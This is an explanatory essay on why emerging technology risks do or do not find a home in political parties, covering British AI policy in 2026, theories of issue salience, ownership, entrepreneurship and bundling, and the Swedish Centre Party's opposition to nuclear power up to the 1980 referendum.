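# How emerging technology risks gain or lack political party representation

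## What it means for a technology risk to be represented by a party

Political parties choose candidates, write election programmes and, once in government, decide which bills take up a legislature's time. They are the usual route into law for most public concerns. A concern has a party home when a party holds a clear position on it and gives it priority over several elections. Opposition to nuclear power has had one in the Green parties of several European countries. Other concerns have no party home for decades, even when most voters share them. Some risks from new technologies have had a party home and others have not, and artificial intelligence (AI) is the case now in dispute. In late 2026 Britain's prime minister was warning in public that humans could lose control of AI, while his government declined to introduce a dedicated AI law.

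### Four steps of representation

A party can represent a technology risk to different degrees. It gives the risk attention when its politicians talk about it. It takes a stated position when it commits to a remedy specific enough for a rival to oppose. It gives the risk priority when it keeps to that remedy even if it must give up something else it wants, such as economic growth or a coalition partner's goodwill. Policy is enacted when a legislature passes the law or a government sets up and funds the agency. A risk has a party home when a party maintains attention, a position and priority for years. Enacted policy is not required, because a small opposition party can consistently support a cause without ever passing a bill. Governments also sometimes enact measures that no party campaigned on.

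Britain's Labour Party took a position on advanced AI but got no further. Its manifesto for the 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* compares this pledge with the government's later plans. Within weeks of Labour's victory, the wording had softened. The King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, committed ministers only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", the technology news site UKTN (2024) reported. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill. The legal news site Mondaq, in *King's Speech 2026* (2026), found AI only in minor parts of other bills, such as a plan for supervised trials of new products.

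Attention still kept rising. Around the start of December 2026, Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. Days later, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, was asked whether Britain should legally require developers to let outsiders test their models. According to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, Reynolds answered that Britain might then lose access to the frontier models, which mostly come from the United States and China.

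Here compulsory testing conflicted with access, and the government chose access. Reynolds makes a reasonable argument that a country that drives developers away has "no one to regulate", but some MPs give testing priority over access. Liam Byrne, who chairs parliament's business committee, has urged ministers to pass a dedicated AI safety law. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government proposed a new clause for a cyber security bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If Parliament passes the clause, Britain will have some binding powers over AI developers through the cyber security bill, without the law that Labour advertised in 2024.

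### Salience and issue ownership

Political scientists use *salience* for the weight that voters or parties give an issue, as distinct from the side they take on it. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, places it in a standard model of voting. In simplified form, a voter's regard U for a politician is

U = a + B × (b₁|S₁ − Q₁| + b₂|S₂ − Q₂| + …)

Here S is what the voter wants on each issue, Q is where the politician stands, a is the starting level of regard, and B is a negative number, so that distance lowers regard. The b's are the salience weights, which add up to 1. Suppose B is −1 and a voter gives the economy a weight of 0.6 and AI a weight of 0.02. Her regard for a party falls by 0.6 if it is one point away from her on the economy, but by only 0.16 if it is eight points away on AI, so a large disagreement about AI matters less to her than a small one about the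 economy.

For the same reason, a policy can fail despite majority support. Good Authority (2024), a site where political scientists write for general readers, gives the example of gun control in the United States. Polls show a majority in favour, but politicians respond to the smaller group of opponents who vote mainly on that issue.

When pollsters ask people to name the "most important problem" facing the country, the answers don't measure salience alone. Wlezien argues that an issue's importance as a problem depends on both how much people care about it and how far conditions are from what they want. People may care a great deal about an issue but not see it as a problem because they are satisfied with current conditions. In polls from 1973 to 2000, Americans named the economy more often when leading economic indicators worsened, as one would expect if the answers partly track how bad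 conditions are. People will therefore tend not to name a risk that has yet to hurt anyone, even if they would care about it a great deal.

*Issue ownership* is a party's reputation among voters as the one best able to handle an issue. It differs from a party home because it exists in voters' minds, regardless of what the party has done. *The Conceptualisation and Measurement of Issue Ownership* (Walgrave, Tresch and Lefevere, 2015) reviewed 35 studies and found that many definitions conflated competence with association. Voters may associate an issue with one party but trust another to handle it. *Party strategies* (Magyar, Wagner and Zur, 2023) concludes from the literature that a party gains votes when voters see it as competent on a salient issue, but does not necessarily gain from association alone. A party that talked about AI more than its rivals could become known for the issue but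 win very few votes from it.

### Valence, position and division

In *Spatial Models of Party Competition* (1963), the political scientist Donald Stokes distinguished *valence issues* from *positional issues* and attacked the idea that parties compete mainly by placing themselves between left and right. Parties compete on competence when nearly everyone wants the same end, as on a valence issue, and take sides on a positional issue. Magyar and colleagues use the economy to show how closely related the two can be. All voters prefer a strong economy, which makes its overall state a valence issue, but whether to strengthen it by raising or cutting taxes is positional.

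Even when nearly everyone shares a goal, as on a valence issue, there is conflict over how to reach it and what to give up for it, though people often overlook this. The statement that humans should keep control of AI is almost purely valence, but a compulsory testing law that might leave the country without access to the best models is positional. Politicians can talk only about the shared goal for a long time, since agreeing with everybody is easy, and voters who hear nothing else may believe that a party represents them when it has not yet made any of these choices.

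A *cross-cutting issue* divides each party internally, setting leaders against their own activists, because it does not follow the main line of party conflict. The standard example in Western Europe is European integration. *Exploiting the cracks* (van de Wardt, de Vries and Hobolt, 2014) describes how parties at both the left and right extremes oppose integration, centrist parties mostly favour it, and large parties on both sides have quarrelled internally over it. Redistribution, by contrast, is a positional issue that is not cross-cutting, because it sets the left against the right, a conflict parties are comfortable with. Earlier research summarised by Hellström and Blomgren found that parties divided internally over the European Union tend to play the issue down. When a rival deliberately raises a cross-cutting issue to split a governing party or coalition, political scientists call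 it a wedge issue.

*Politicisation* is the process by which parties come to compete openly over an issue. Scholars of the European Union look for three signs of it together: rising salience, diverging opinions, and more people and organisations taking part. Salience alone is not enough, because a subject can lead the news while all the parties say much the same about it.

*Partisan polarisation* is the moving apart of the parties' politicians or supporters on an issue. People often mistakenly infer it from a divided public. Atkinson's *The two faces of issue polarisation and their impact on party competition* separates issues that split the electorate as a whole from issues that split it by party. In surveys from six Western European countries, the two kinds of division were only weakly related. They can also change separately over time. An essay from the Hoover Institution argues that the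 American public as a whole has not polarised, but that the parties stand further apart because liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats have largely disappeared. An issue on which half of each party's voters disagree with the other half is badly placed to gain representation, because no party can gain by voicing it without losing some of its own supporters.

### What makes a technology risk hard to take up

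Technology risks are harder still for a party to represent, partly because their probability is uncertain. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Reynolds has called some of the recent warnings "fairly hyperbolic", according to LBC's *UK 'cannot put the brakes on AI' using domestic legislation*. There is no series of past catastrophes from which to settle the matter. A party that stakes its reputation on the danger looks foolish if nothing happens, and it may look just as foolish if its policy prevented the catastrophe.

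Harm may also come late, or be spread so widely that no one person loses much. Politicians face voters every few years, and harm that arrives three elections from now will occur when someone else is in office. Global warming is the best-studied case. For years, few Americans named it when asked for the most important problem facing the country "today". In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) asked a new version of the question and found more concern about warming and the environment, so some of the apparent indifference came from the wording. It does not follow that this concern would decide votes.

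Voters are less able to check whether a party has kept its word when the subject is technical. At Labour's 2026 conference the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could outmanoeuvre human control. He argued that the country lacks the power and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports this claim alongside the view of John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS. Buyers thinks Narayan was overstating the law, because a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil suit from the owners but probably commits no crime. If a minister and a specialist lawyer disagree about whether a ban exists, an ordinary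 voter has little hope of judging whether a party has kept a promise to introduce one.

Another feature is that the gains from a new technology often go to a few firms with strong reasons to lobby, while the people at risk each have little reason to organise. Hansen, in *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, an opinion piece from the Labour left, blames the fate of the 2024 pledge largely on this imbalance and on the sums that American technology companies spend on influencing governments. That is a partisan reading, and Reynolds's worry about access would explain the same outcome without it. A further feature is the lack of any existing group of victims. Parties grew up around people who already knew they had something in common, such as miners or churchgoers, whereas the victims of a future accident are not yet an organised group.

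Few technology risks have all of these features. A nuclear power station is technically obscure, but it has neighbours. A dangerous medicine has patients, who can sue its manufacturer. A risk's features can also change, because one bad accident creates victims and gives them a date to point to. In late 2026, an attack that Burnham described as "AI-enabled" knocked out some services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which gave some people a complaint about a risk that had been mostly hypothetical.

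### Three strands of concern about AI

"AI risk" is too broad for a party to simply support or oppose. One strand covers lost jobs and harm to people who use AI products, including children. Some people have already been harmed in these ways, others can easily imagine it happening to them, and the remedies resemble policies that parties already debate. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, studied speeches about AI and work from 33 parliaments and found recognisable party differences. The radical left most clearly favoured restriction, while the mainstream and radical right favoured letting the technology develop freely.

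Data centres, the large buildings of computers that run AI, are another concern. Opponents object to their environmental damage and their demands on local land and power. This is the most local of the three concerns and the easiest to organise around, because the people affected live near each other and can name the site.

The remaining category is catastrophic AI risk, meaning mass harm from AI, including loss of human control over it. It comes closest to having all the features that make a risk hard for parties to represent: disputed odds, future victims who do not yet know they will be harmed, and a few companies with a great deal to gain.

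A party may represent one strand of a technology risk and ignore another. In December 2026 Robert Jenrick, speaking for the right-wing party Reform UK, said that it was "very worried" about AI. He called the technology dangerous, but the reason he spelled out, as LBC reported it, was that Britain lives mostly from services and so faces exceptional economic disruption. That reason does not commit Reform to a view on loss of control. Remedies for other strands do not address loss of control either. If a council refuses planning permission for a data centre, the model that would have run there can run somewhere else, and retraining office workers does not change the most powerful systems. The strands also compete for the same limited attention, and Breese describes British legislators as caught between preventing future catastrophe and dealing with harm already under way.

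### Plurality and proportional elections

How easily a neglected concern gains party representation depends partly on the voting rules. Under a plurality system, as in Britain and most of the United States, each district elects one member, and the candidate with the most votes wins even without a majority. A party with 8 per cent of the vote in every district normally wins nothing, though a small party whose voters all live in one region may do well. Under proportional representation, parties receive seats roughly in line with their share of the vote, often above a minimum such as 5 per cent, so the same 8 per cent would bring about 50 seats in a parliament of 650. Plurality rules therefore push people with a new cause to work inside a large party, while proportional rules let them found their own. But proportional elections seldom give one party a majority, and parties that hope to govern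 together have reason to avoid subjects that would divide them. Van de Wardt and colleagues recount that the Danish mainstream right held back from campaigning on immigration, despite the issue's electoral appeal, while it governed with the Social Liberals, who wanted a more open policy.

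## Theories of why parties adopt or avoid new issues

The Danish mainstream right kept quiet about immigration to protect a coalition. Coalitions can't fully explain why parties avoid issues, because parties in two-party systems also neglect many of them. Some political scientists trace new issues to losing politicians who want to compete on something else, or to organised groups that decide whom a party nominates. Others think parties mostly respond to events.

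### Conflicts that displace other conflicts

The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider (1960) argues in *The Displacement of Conflicts* that most issues fail because a stronger conflict crowds them out. Suppose the main political conflict is between workers and employers. A new conflict between believers and unbelievers would put some workers on the same side as some employers. People can't fight both battles at full strength, because the new one turns some of their allies into enemies, so they have to choose which matters more to them. Politicians who want the new conflict to dominate must therefore let the old one fade.

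The greatest danger to a cause is a bigger conflict, perhaps an unrelated one, that draws away its audience. In the 1890s, American conservatives revived the hostility between North and South to break up the Populists, a radical farmers' movement. Southern and western farmers had similar economic complaints, but this hostility put them on opposite sides. A new conflict is most likely to succeed when it is intense and visible, when it lines up with existing divisions, and when many people are already unhappy with the current alignment. A technology risk that cuts across the parties lacks the advantage of lining up with existing divisions.

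Both parties may also suppress an issue because neither expects to survive the fight over it. Writing in 1960, Schattschneider thought that neither major American party could risk being anti-immigrant. In 2016 Donald Trump campaigned on immigration, an issue that most Republican leaders would arguably have preferred to keep low on the agenda, as McCarty and Schickler (2018) note in *On the Theory of Parties*. Shared silence can evidently end, but it is hard to predict from Schattschneider's argument when it will. Unless someone can measure a conflict's intensity before it prevails over others, whichever conflict prevails will look more intense afterwards, and no outcome could count against the theory. Schattschneider was candid about the theory's status, saying in an address published as *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957) that a point of view "is not something that can be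 proved".

### Keeping issues off the agenda

An issue may also fail to develop because no institution exists to deal with it. Schattschneider wrote that some issues "are organized into politics while others are organized out", and observed that a sure way to stop a conflict from developing is to provide no arena for it and no public agency with the power to act. If a legislature has no committee responsible for a new technology, for example, it is nobody's job to hold hearings on its dangers.

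In the early 1960s, when scholars often studied power by looking at who won open disputes, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that people also have power when they can confine decisions to "safe" issues. They can do this by using a community's values, institutions and procedures to keep threatening demands off the agenda, which Bachrach and Baratz called *nondecision-making*. For example, a town council might never debate river pollution by the town's largest employer because every councillor knows that the employer could leave. A researcher who studied only the council's votes would wrongly conclude that the employer had no influence over environmental policy.

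If they are right, the absence of a public argument about a risk is poor evidence that people accept it. But exclusion is hard to tell apart from indifference. In *Nondecisions and Power*, Debnam (1975) objected that the concept of nondecisions had not become a useful analytic tool, and that the ordinary study of decisions could do anything it did. The concept also conflates covert control with the general bias of a political system. A minister who drops a bill after a private call from a company has made a decision, which someone with access to the papers could trace. But if nobody in a town has ever thought of its river as the council's business, there may be no decision to find. Debnam's criticism does not rule out that powerful people exclude issues, but anyone who alleges this in a particular case should be able to show that somebody raised the demand and somebody else stopped it.

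In *Political Entrepreneurs*, Catherine de Vries and Sara Hobolt compare western Europe's dominant parties with *challenger parties*, which they define as parties that have never sat in a national cabinet. According to a review by Schulte-Cloos (2021), their evidence includes manifestos in which the dominant parties gave much less space than challengers to divisive issues such as immigration and European integration. De Vries and Hobolt call this issue avoidance. However, a party's motive cannot be inferred from how little space its manifesto gives an issue. The party may be suppressing an issue that could split it, or its leaders may think the issue unimportant.

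### Losing parties as a source of new issues

Edward Carmines and James Stimson, who studied how race transformed American politics, based their theory of *issue evolution* on politicians' incentives. *Issue entrepreneurship and multiparty competition* (Hobolt and de Vries, 2015) summarises the theory. A majority party wants to keep fighting over the issues that won it its position. The minority party keeps losing on those issues, so it has good reason to look for one that would break up the majority. Politicians move first, and the electorate realigns afterwards. Carmines and Stimson drew on natural selection because rival politicians put forward many issues and few survive. An issue on which the parties agree perfectly is unlikely to survive.

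Scholars have used this theory to explain how slavery, racial segregation and abortion became party issues in the United States. In a two-party system, it predicts that new issues will come from the party out of power. Its account of racial segregation is open to doubt, however. *A Theory of Political Parties* (Bawn, Cohen and colleagues, 2012) cites several studies that trace the realignment over race in the 1940s and 1950s to interest groups and activists inside the party coalitions. If those studies are right, politicians took up the issue more because of pressure from their own side than because it looked promising.

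The forecast also needs to change for countries with many parties, where an opposition party is not necessarily a loser. A large opposition party may avoid a divisive new issue to keep its future coalition partners. Hobolt and de Vries therefore look for parties that risk less by raising such an issue. They define an *issue entrepreneur* as a party that promotes a neglected issue and takes a different position on it from the mainstream parties.

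In one theory, a party is more likely to become an issue entrepreneur when it is losing on the main line of party conflict, which in western Europe runs from left to right. A party counts as more of a loser if it has never been in government, lost votes at the last election, or stands far from the average party. The theory also predicts that the party will prefer an issue on which its members agree with each other and its position is close to the average voter's.

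Hobolt and de Vries tested this on European integration, with data on 160 parties in 14 west European countries from 1984 to 2006. Experts had rated the importance of Europe in each party's public stance from 1 to 5, and the leadership's support for integration from 1 to 7. Hobolt and de Vries measured entrepreneurship by multiplying the importance rating by how much more sceptical of integration the party was than the average party in its country. A party two points more sceptical than average scores 8 if its importance rating is 4, and 4 if the rating is 2. A party with the average position scores zero whatever its importance rating.

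Experience of government made the clearest difference. Parties that had never governed scored 1.33 points higher than parties in office, other things being equal, while opposition parties that had governed before scored almost exactly the same as parties in office. A party's score also rose by 0.18 for each point of distance from the average party on a left–right scale from 0 to 10, and by 0.04 for each percentage point of the vote it had lost. A party would therefore have to lose about 33 percentage points in one election to match the effect of never having governed.

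The results on the choice of issue also fitted the propositions. Parties close to the average voter on Europe scored higher on entrepreneurship. Internal disagreement lowered a party's score, but only among political losers, perhaps because a marginal party has few activists and a quarrel among them would do it serious harm. The experts had rated parties in only seven of the years, and Hobolt and de Vries filled in the years between by assuming steady change. When they used only the seven survey years, losers were still more entrepreneurial and disagreement still lowered their scores. Among other parties, though, disagreement was now associated with more entrepreneurship, which the theory does not predict.

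These are associations on one issue, and the measure picks up only entrepreneurs who are sceptical of Europe. A survey question with three possible answers locates the average voter only imprecisely. Hobolt and de Vries also acknowledge that they can't distinguish an issue that parties have long ignored from one that is entirely new, which matters for new technologies. They mention stem cell research in the United States as a possible case of a new issue and expect the same logic to apply, but a study of European integration can't show that it does.

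Issue entrepreneurship seems to win votes. *When dimensions collide* (2012), another study of European integration, found that parties using the strategy did better in elections, and that concern about Europe made voters more likely to choose parties that were losing on the older issues. If technology risks work the same way, the first party to press one will probably be small, united on the subject and without experience of government. Success could then give it less reason to keep pressing the issue. The German Greens stopped being challengers in de Vries and Hobolt's sense when they joined a national government, and they then had a reputation as a coalition partner to protect.

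### Parties as coalitions of groups

Bawn and colleagues think most scholars give politicians too large a role. They describe American parties as coalitions of *policy demanders*, organised groups that work within a party to secure policies they care about intensely. The groups may be businesses protecting their income or activists with high-minded aims. They agree on a programme, make sure the party nominates candidates committed to it, and then help those candidates win.

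To explain why groups choosing a candidate stay together, Bawn and colleagues borrow an example that Schwartz and Aldrich developed to explain why legislators form parties. In a legislature with three members, each member proposes a bill that gives her own district a benefit of 3 and each of the other districts a loss of 1. If all three vote purely for their own districts, every bill fails and no district gains anything. If all the bills pass, each district has a net gain of 1. Two members can do better by passing their own two bills and blocking the third. Their districts each gain 3 and lose 1, for a net gain of 2, while the remaining district loses 2.

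In their illustration, shepherds want a tariff on wool, teachers want new schools, clergy want to restrict alcohol, and coffee growers want a highway. Each group is too small to govern alone, and most voters would rather not pay for any of this. The groups trim their demands until all can accept the package. They then find a candidate who will deliver it and who campaigns on economic growth and national defence.

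Groups can best apply pressure when a party is choosing its nominees. A group that donates to a sitting politician can't easily tell whether she is working for its cause in private, so it is safer to put someone in office who already agrees with it. Candidates seeking a nomination badly need help, few people vote in primaries, and those who do can't use the party label to choose because all the candidates share it. An advocacy coalition, by contrast, may include officials and researchers who have no say over who runs.

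The groups can do this because of what Bawn and colleagues call the *electoral blind spot*, the range of policies among which voters don't notice a difference. Within it, a party can serve its groups without losing votes. An earlier draft of *A Theory of Political Parties* cites a survey of people who voted in the 2000 American election, in which only 57 per cent correctly named the Republicans as the majority party in the House of Representatives before the election, and 10 per cent named the Democrats. If those who got it wrong were guessing, about as many others probably guessed right, which leaves about 47 per cent who knew.

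Outside the blind spot it has to weigh policy against the chance of winning. Let U be the value to the party of having a candidate in office and p her chance of being the winner. The draft's authors reason that a party will prefer a moderate to a radical when

p(radical) × U(radical) < p(moderate) × U(moderate)

Suppose the groups value a radical in office at 10 and a moderate at 6. If the radical has a 40 per cent chance of winning and the moderate a 60 per cent chance, nominating the radical has an expected value of 4 and nominating the moderate 3.6, so they nominate the radical. If voters notice the radical's extremism and her chance falls to 30 per cent, her expected value drops to 3 and they nominate the moderate instead.

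On this account, a party might take up a technology risk that few voters have heard of if a group in its coalition insists. It might also ignore a risk that most voters fear, especially if the industry concerned belongs to the coalition. Majority opinion would matter mainly when something brought the issue out of voters' blind spot.

McCarty and Schickler accept that groups matter but think the group-based theory of parties leaves too little room for voters and politicians. If one party's groups want something unpopular, the other party can gain by telling voters about it. Democrats, for instance, have an incentive to publicise which taxpayers gain most from a Republican tax cut. Voters' blind spot on an issue therefore depends partly on competition between the parties. They also point out that the theory does not explain which groups will form coalitions, so it gives little guidance on which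 party a new group would join.

The best-known prediction of Bawn and colleagues' theory has done badly. Scholars in the same school argued that party insiders settle presidential nominations through endorsements before anyone votes, in what they called the invisible primary. They failed to predict the nominations of Barack Obama and Donald Trump, and greatly underestimated how well Bernie Sanders would do against Hillary Clinton. In 2016 many prominent Republicans held back from endorsing Jeb Bush or Marco Rubio because both were polling poorly, so the insiders were following the voters. Bawn and colleagues concede that decisive tests of their theory are hard to find, since nominations are poorly documented and responsiveness is difficult to measure.

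A group doesn't necessarily gain by joining one party. In the older studies that McCarty and Schickler review, farmers, business groups and veterans did especially well because they had strong connections in both American parties. Labour unions tied themselves to one party and gained a say in its decisions, but they were vulnerable whenever the other party won. Political scientists have also argued that a party may take for granted a group that has no other party to turn to, such as black voters in the Democratic Party.

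### Do parties or events come first?

A party can campaign on an issue for years without persuading the public that it matters, and the public sometimes takes up an issue before parties do. Research on immigration in Europe provides good evidence of both.

In *The Impact of Societal Factors, Mainstream Parties and Niche Parties*, a study of Denmark from 1974 to 2003, van de Wardt found that trends, events and public opinion explained very little about why immigration became a political issue there. Anti-immigrant niche parties started the process, and competition between them and the mainstream parties continued it. Bonnie Meguid, known for her theory of how larger parties respond to niche parties, defines them as parties that reject class-based politics and campaign on a few new issues.

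*Desperate needs, desperate deeds* (2015), which covers the same years and adds European integration, shows that mainstream opposition parties then followed the niche parties in taking up the issues. Governing parties ignored the niche parties and paid more attention only after the mainstream opposition had done so. The paper explains this with prospect theory, a psychological theory that people take more risks when they are losing. An opposition party has lost power and will risk taking up a new issue, whereas a governing party wants to keep what it has.

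Hobolt and de Vries found no difference between governing parties and opposition parties with experience of office. Their finding may be compatible with the Danish study's, because they measured how far a party stood apart from the others, while the Danish study measured attention. An experienced opposition party may well avoid starting an argument about immigration but join one that other parties have started.

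Dennison and Kriesi (2023), in *Explaining Europe's transformed electoral landscape*, put much more weight on events. They examined immigration, unemployment and the environment in the 28 countries then in the European Union. They measured public salience with surveys from 2005 to 2019 that asked people to name the two most important issues facing their country. They measured parties' priorities by the space each issue received in manifestos, giving larger parties more weight. They looked at changes within each country so that permanent differences between countries would not affect the results.

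Real-world conditions had large effects on public concern about two of the issues. When the number of new immigrants per head rose by one standard deviation, the share of people naming immigration as an important issue rose by 8.4 percentage points. A one standard deviation rise in the unemployment rate increased the share naming unemployment by 17.3 points. These conditions had no direct effect on party manifestos, but parties paid more attention to immigration and the environment when the public did. Radical right parties gained votes as more people came to see immigration as important, even though views on policy hardly changed.

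The environment was different. Public concern about it was more strongly associated with manifestos than with the weather. When temperatures were unusually high, by one standard deviation, the share naming the environment rose by only 0.7 points, and even that disappeared once Dennison and Kriesi allowed for trends common to all of Europe. This may be partly because they measured only how far each month's temperature in the capital departed from the historical average. Floods or fires might have had a larger effect.

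The evidence on whether public concern or party attention came first is also uneven. A test of whether one helps predict the other's later course showed public concern leading party attention on immigration, but did not confirm this for unemployment or the environment. Manifestos appear only at elections, so they miss much of what parties do in between. Dennison and Kriesi add that all three issues were associated with crises during these years, and that parties may have more influence over the agenda in calmer times.

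The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different stages. Van de Wardt studied how immigration first became an issue between Danish parties. Dennison and Kriesi's data begin in 2005, when much of Europe already had radical right and green parties with established reputations. A surge of public concern could send votes to those parties immediately, but it would not necessarily have created them. In Germany the share of people naming immigration rose from under 10 per cent to over 80 per cent in two years, far faster than a new party can usually build an organisation and a reputation.

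If people experience a technology's harm directly, as they do with unemployment, events may raise public concern with little help from politicians. Party activity probably matters more when the danger is gradual or has not yet materialised, although a single comparison between unemployment and temperature is weak evidence for this.

### Issue bundling, or how a majority can lose

Public concern may still fail to change a party's position, because voters must decide on all issues at once. In *Issue unbundling via citizens' initiatives*, Besley and Coate (2000) argue that when each citizen has one vote and each candidate offers a bundle of policies, known as *issue bundling*, policy on a particular issue can end up far from what most citizens want. In the published version, Besley and Coate (2008) identify three reasons why electoral competition may fail to bring policy into line with majority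 opinion, all of which depend on each citizen having only one vote.

An invented election shows the mechanism. Two candidates, Ames and Brook, would each get 500 of 1,000 votes if nobody mentioned a proposed safety rule. The rule is favoured by 700 voters, but only 10 of them would switch their vote over it. The other 300 oppose it, and 30 of them would switch. In this example, Ames and Brook each start with 5 of the potential switchers who favour the rule and 15 of those who oppose it.

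If Ames supports the rule and Brook opposes it, Ames gains 5 voters but loses 15, and Brook wins by 510 votes to 490. If they take the same position, nobody has a reason to switch and they tie. Each candidate therefore does better by opposing the rule, which brings a win instead of a tie if the other supports it, and a tie instead of a defeat if the other opposes it. So both candidates oppose a rule that 70 per cent of voters want.

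Now suppose that 50 of the 700 supporters would switch. If only Ames supports the rule, she gains 25 voters, loses 15 and wins by 510 to 490. Supporting the rule is now each candidate's better choice whatever the other does, so both support it. Public opinion is still 700 to 300, and the only change is in how many people would switch their vote over the rule.

Opponents of the rule may have money as well as votes. Suppose they promise, perhaps through a super PAC, to spend against any candidate who supports the rule while her rival opposes it. If their advertising would keep 25 of Ames's voters at home, she would fall from 510 votes to 485 and Brook would win with 490, so both candidates go back to opposing the rule.

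| Who would act on the rule | Votes for the candidate who supports it | Votes for the candidate who opposes it | What both candidates choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 supporters, 30 opponents | 490 | 510 | Oppose |
| 50 supporters, 30 opponents | 510 | 490 | Support |
| 50 supporters, 30 opponents, and spending worth 25 votes | 485 | 490 | Oppose |

In general, supporting the rule gains a candidate votes when s > o + m, where s is the number of supporters who would switch, o is the number of opponents who would switch, and m is the number of votes the opposition's money is worth. The opponents therefore only have to make up the 20-vote gap among people who would switch, rather than the 400-vote gap in public opinion. If the candidates believe the opponents' threat to spend, both oppose the rule and the money goes unspent, so a study of campaign spending would not detect its influence. Bachrach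 and Baratz had this kind of influence in mind, although here a researcher could at least look for the threat.

The example assumes that the candidates are otherwise tied, care only about winning, and know how many people would switch. It also assumes that voters hear and believe the candidates' promises. If Ames were 100 votes ahead for other reasons, she could support the rule in any of these cases and still win. A candidate who cared about the rule itself might accept a somewhat lower chance of winning to get it. If candidates don't know the numbers, they may rely on whoever contacts them, which favours the better organised side. And if voters never learn where the candidates stand, the rule falls into the blind spot and policy demanders can settle it among themselves.

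The outcome also depends on which candidate motivated voters already support. The first case changes if all 30 strong opponents already vote for Brook, while the 10 strong supporters are still split evenly. If Ames supports the rule and Brook opposes it, Ames gains 5 voters and loses none. If Ames opposes it and Brook supports it, Ames gains 30 and loses 5. Ames benefits whenever they disagree and Brook benefits by copying her, so neither has a position that is best whatever the other does. This makes the rule a wedge issue that Ames will want to talk about.

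Parties may also choose candidates for their policies, not just their chances of winning. In the technical appendix to *Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives* (2008), the majority group within each party, which has its own policy preferences, chooses the candidate. A position held by most of the public could then lose because its supporters are a minority within the winning party.

Voters in a two-party system often have to give up one policy they want in order to get another. The survey experiment *Issue-bundling* gives the example of a secular, high-income American who supports gay rights and wants lower taxes. Political scientists commonly assume that such a person votes on the issue more salient to her, but this is hard to establish with ordinary surveys.

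Proportional elections would help voters who put a safety rule above everything else only if there were enough of them to reach the threshold for winning seats. If the threshold were 5 per cent, that would take at least 50 in every 1,000 voters.

Besley and Coate's remedy is the citizens' initiative, which lets people put a law directly to a popular vote. People can then vote on the rule separately from everything else the candidates stand for. If all 1,000 people vote, the rule passes by 700 to 300. Besley and Coate attach important caveats to their case for initiatives, and in this example low turnout could change the result. If the only people who vote are those who would have switched candidates over the rule in the first case, it loses by 30 votes to 10.

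## Case histories of nuclear power, genetically modified crops and embryo research

In March 1980 Swedes voted on nuclear power separately from everything else their parties stood for, much as Besley and Coate would recommend. By then the issue had helped to defeat one government and had broken up another, mostly because of the Centre Party, a former farmers' party that had become the main political opponent of reactors.

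### Sweden's Centre Party and the 1980 referendum

Few Swedish politicians argued about nuclear power before 1973. That year Hannes Alfvén, a Nobel laureate in physics who had worked for the Swedish nuclear company AB Atomenergi, urged delegates at the Centre Party's conference to reconsider nuclear power in an emotional speech. The state-owned utility Vattenfall, in its own history of the period, treats the speech as the turning point.

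Opposition to reactors suited Sweden's Centre Party, which believed in small, self-sufficient communities. Petersson (1978), in *The 1976 Election*, maps the Swedish parties along two lines of conflict, one between labour and capital and an older one between industrial towns and the countryside. Party positions on nuclear power did not follow the first line. The Social Democrats and the Conservatives both favoured it, the Liberals wanted fewer plants, and the Communists disagreed among themselves. On the second line, the Centre Party had a position to itself. This fits Schattschneider's view that a new conflict does best when it lines up with an existing division, although this division had mattered most in the 1890s. Hobolt and de Vries's theory fits less well. Their findings would lead one to expect an inexperienced outsider, but the Centre Party had already governed in the 1950s and had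 about a quarter of the vote.

A month before Sweden's 1976 election, nuclear power seemed forgotten as an issue. The governing Social Democrats avoided it because a significant minority of their voters disagreed with the party line. Then, on 25 August, the Centre leader Thorbjörn Fälldin said that Sweden could dismantle all its nuclear plants by 1985, and promised never to join a government that started up another one. Nuclear power dominated the rest of the campaign. Petersson's survey of about 2,700 people found that the Centre Party won voters over from the Social Democrats, the Liberals and the Conservatives on the issue. The party finished one percentage point below its 1973 result, but it had been heading for a much worse one. The Social Democrats lost office after 44 years, and Petersson considers nuclear power one of three decisive issues.

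Fälldin became prime minister in a coalition with the Liberals and Conservatives. According to Petersson (1979), in *The Government Crisis in Sweden*, these parties had kept quiet about reactors during the campaign so that the Centre Party could take votes from the Social Democrats, but they had no intention of giving way afterwards. Fälldin broke his promise at once by accepting the start of a reactor at Barsebäck. In September 1978 the coalition refused permission for two more unless the industry could show that the waste could be stored in solid rock. Centre activists took this as approval. Fälldin then demanded a final stop or a referendum from his partners, and when they refused he resigned. By then, two years of compromises on nuclear power had hurt the Centre Party in the polls.

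By the spring of 1979 the other three large parties had agreed on a programme of twelve reactors. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania disrupted that agreement within days. On 4 April the Social Democratic leader, Olof Palme, backed a referendum. Petersson attributes the reversal mainly to growing opposition among party members and to how Palme expected voters to react. An election was due in September, and holding the referendum the following year would spare the Social Democrats from defending reactors during the campaign.

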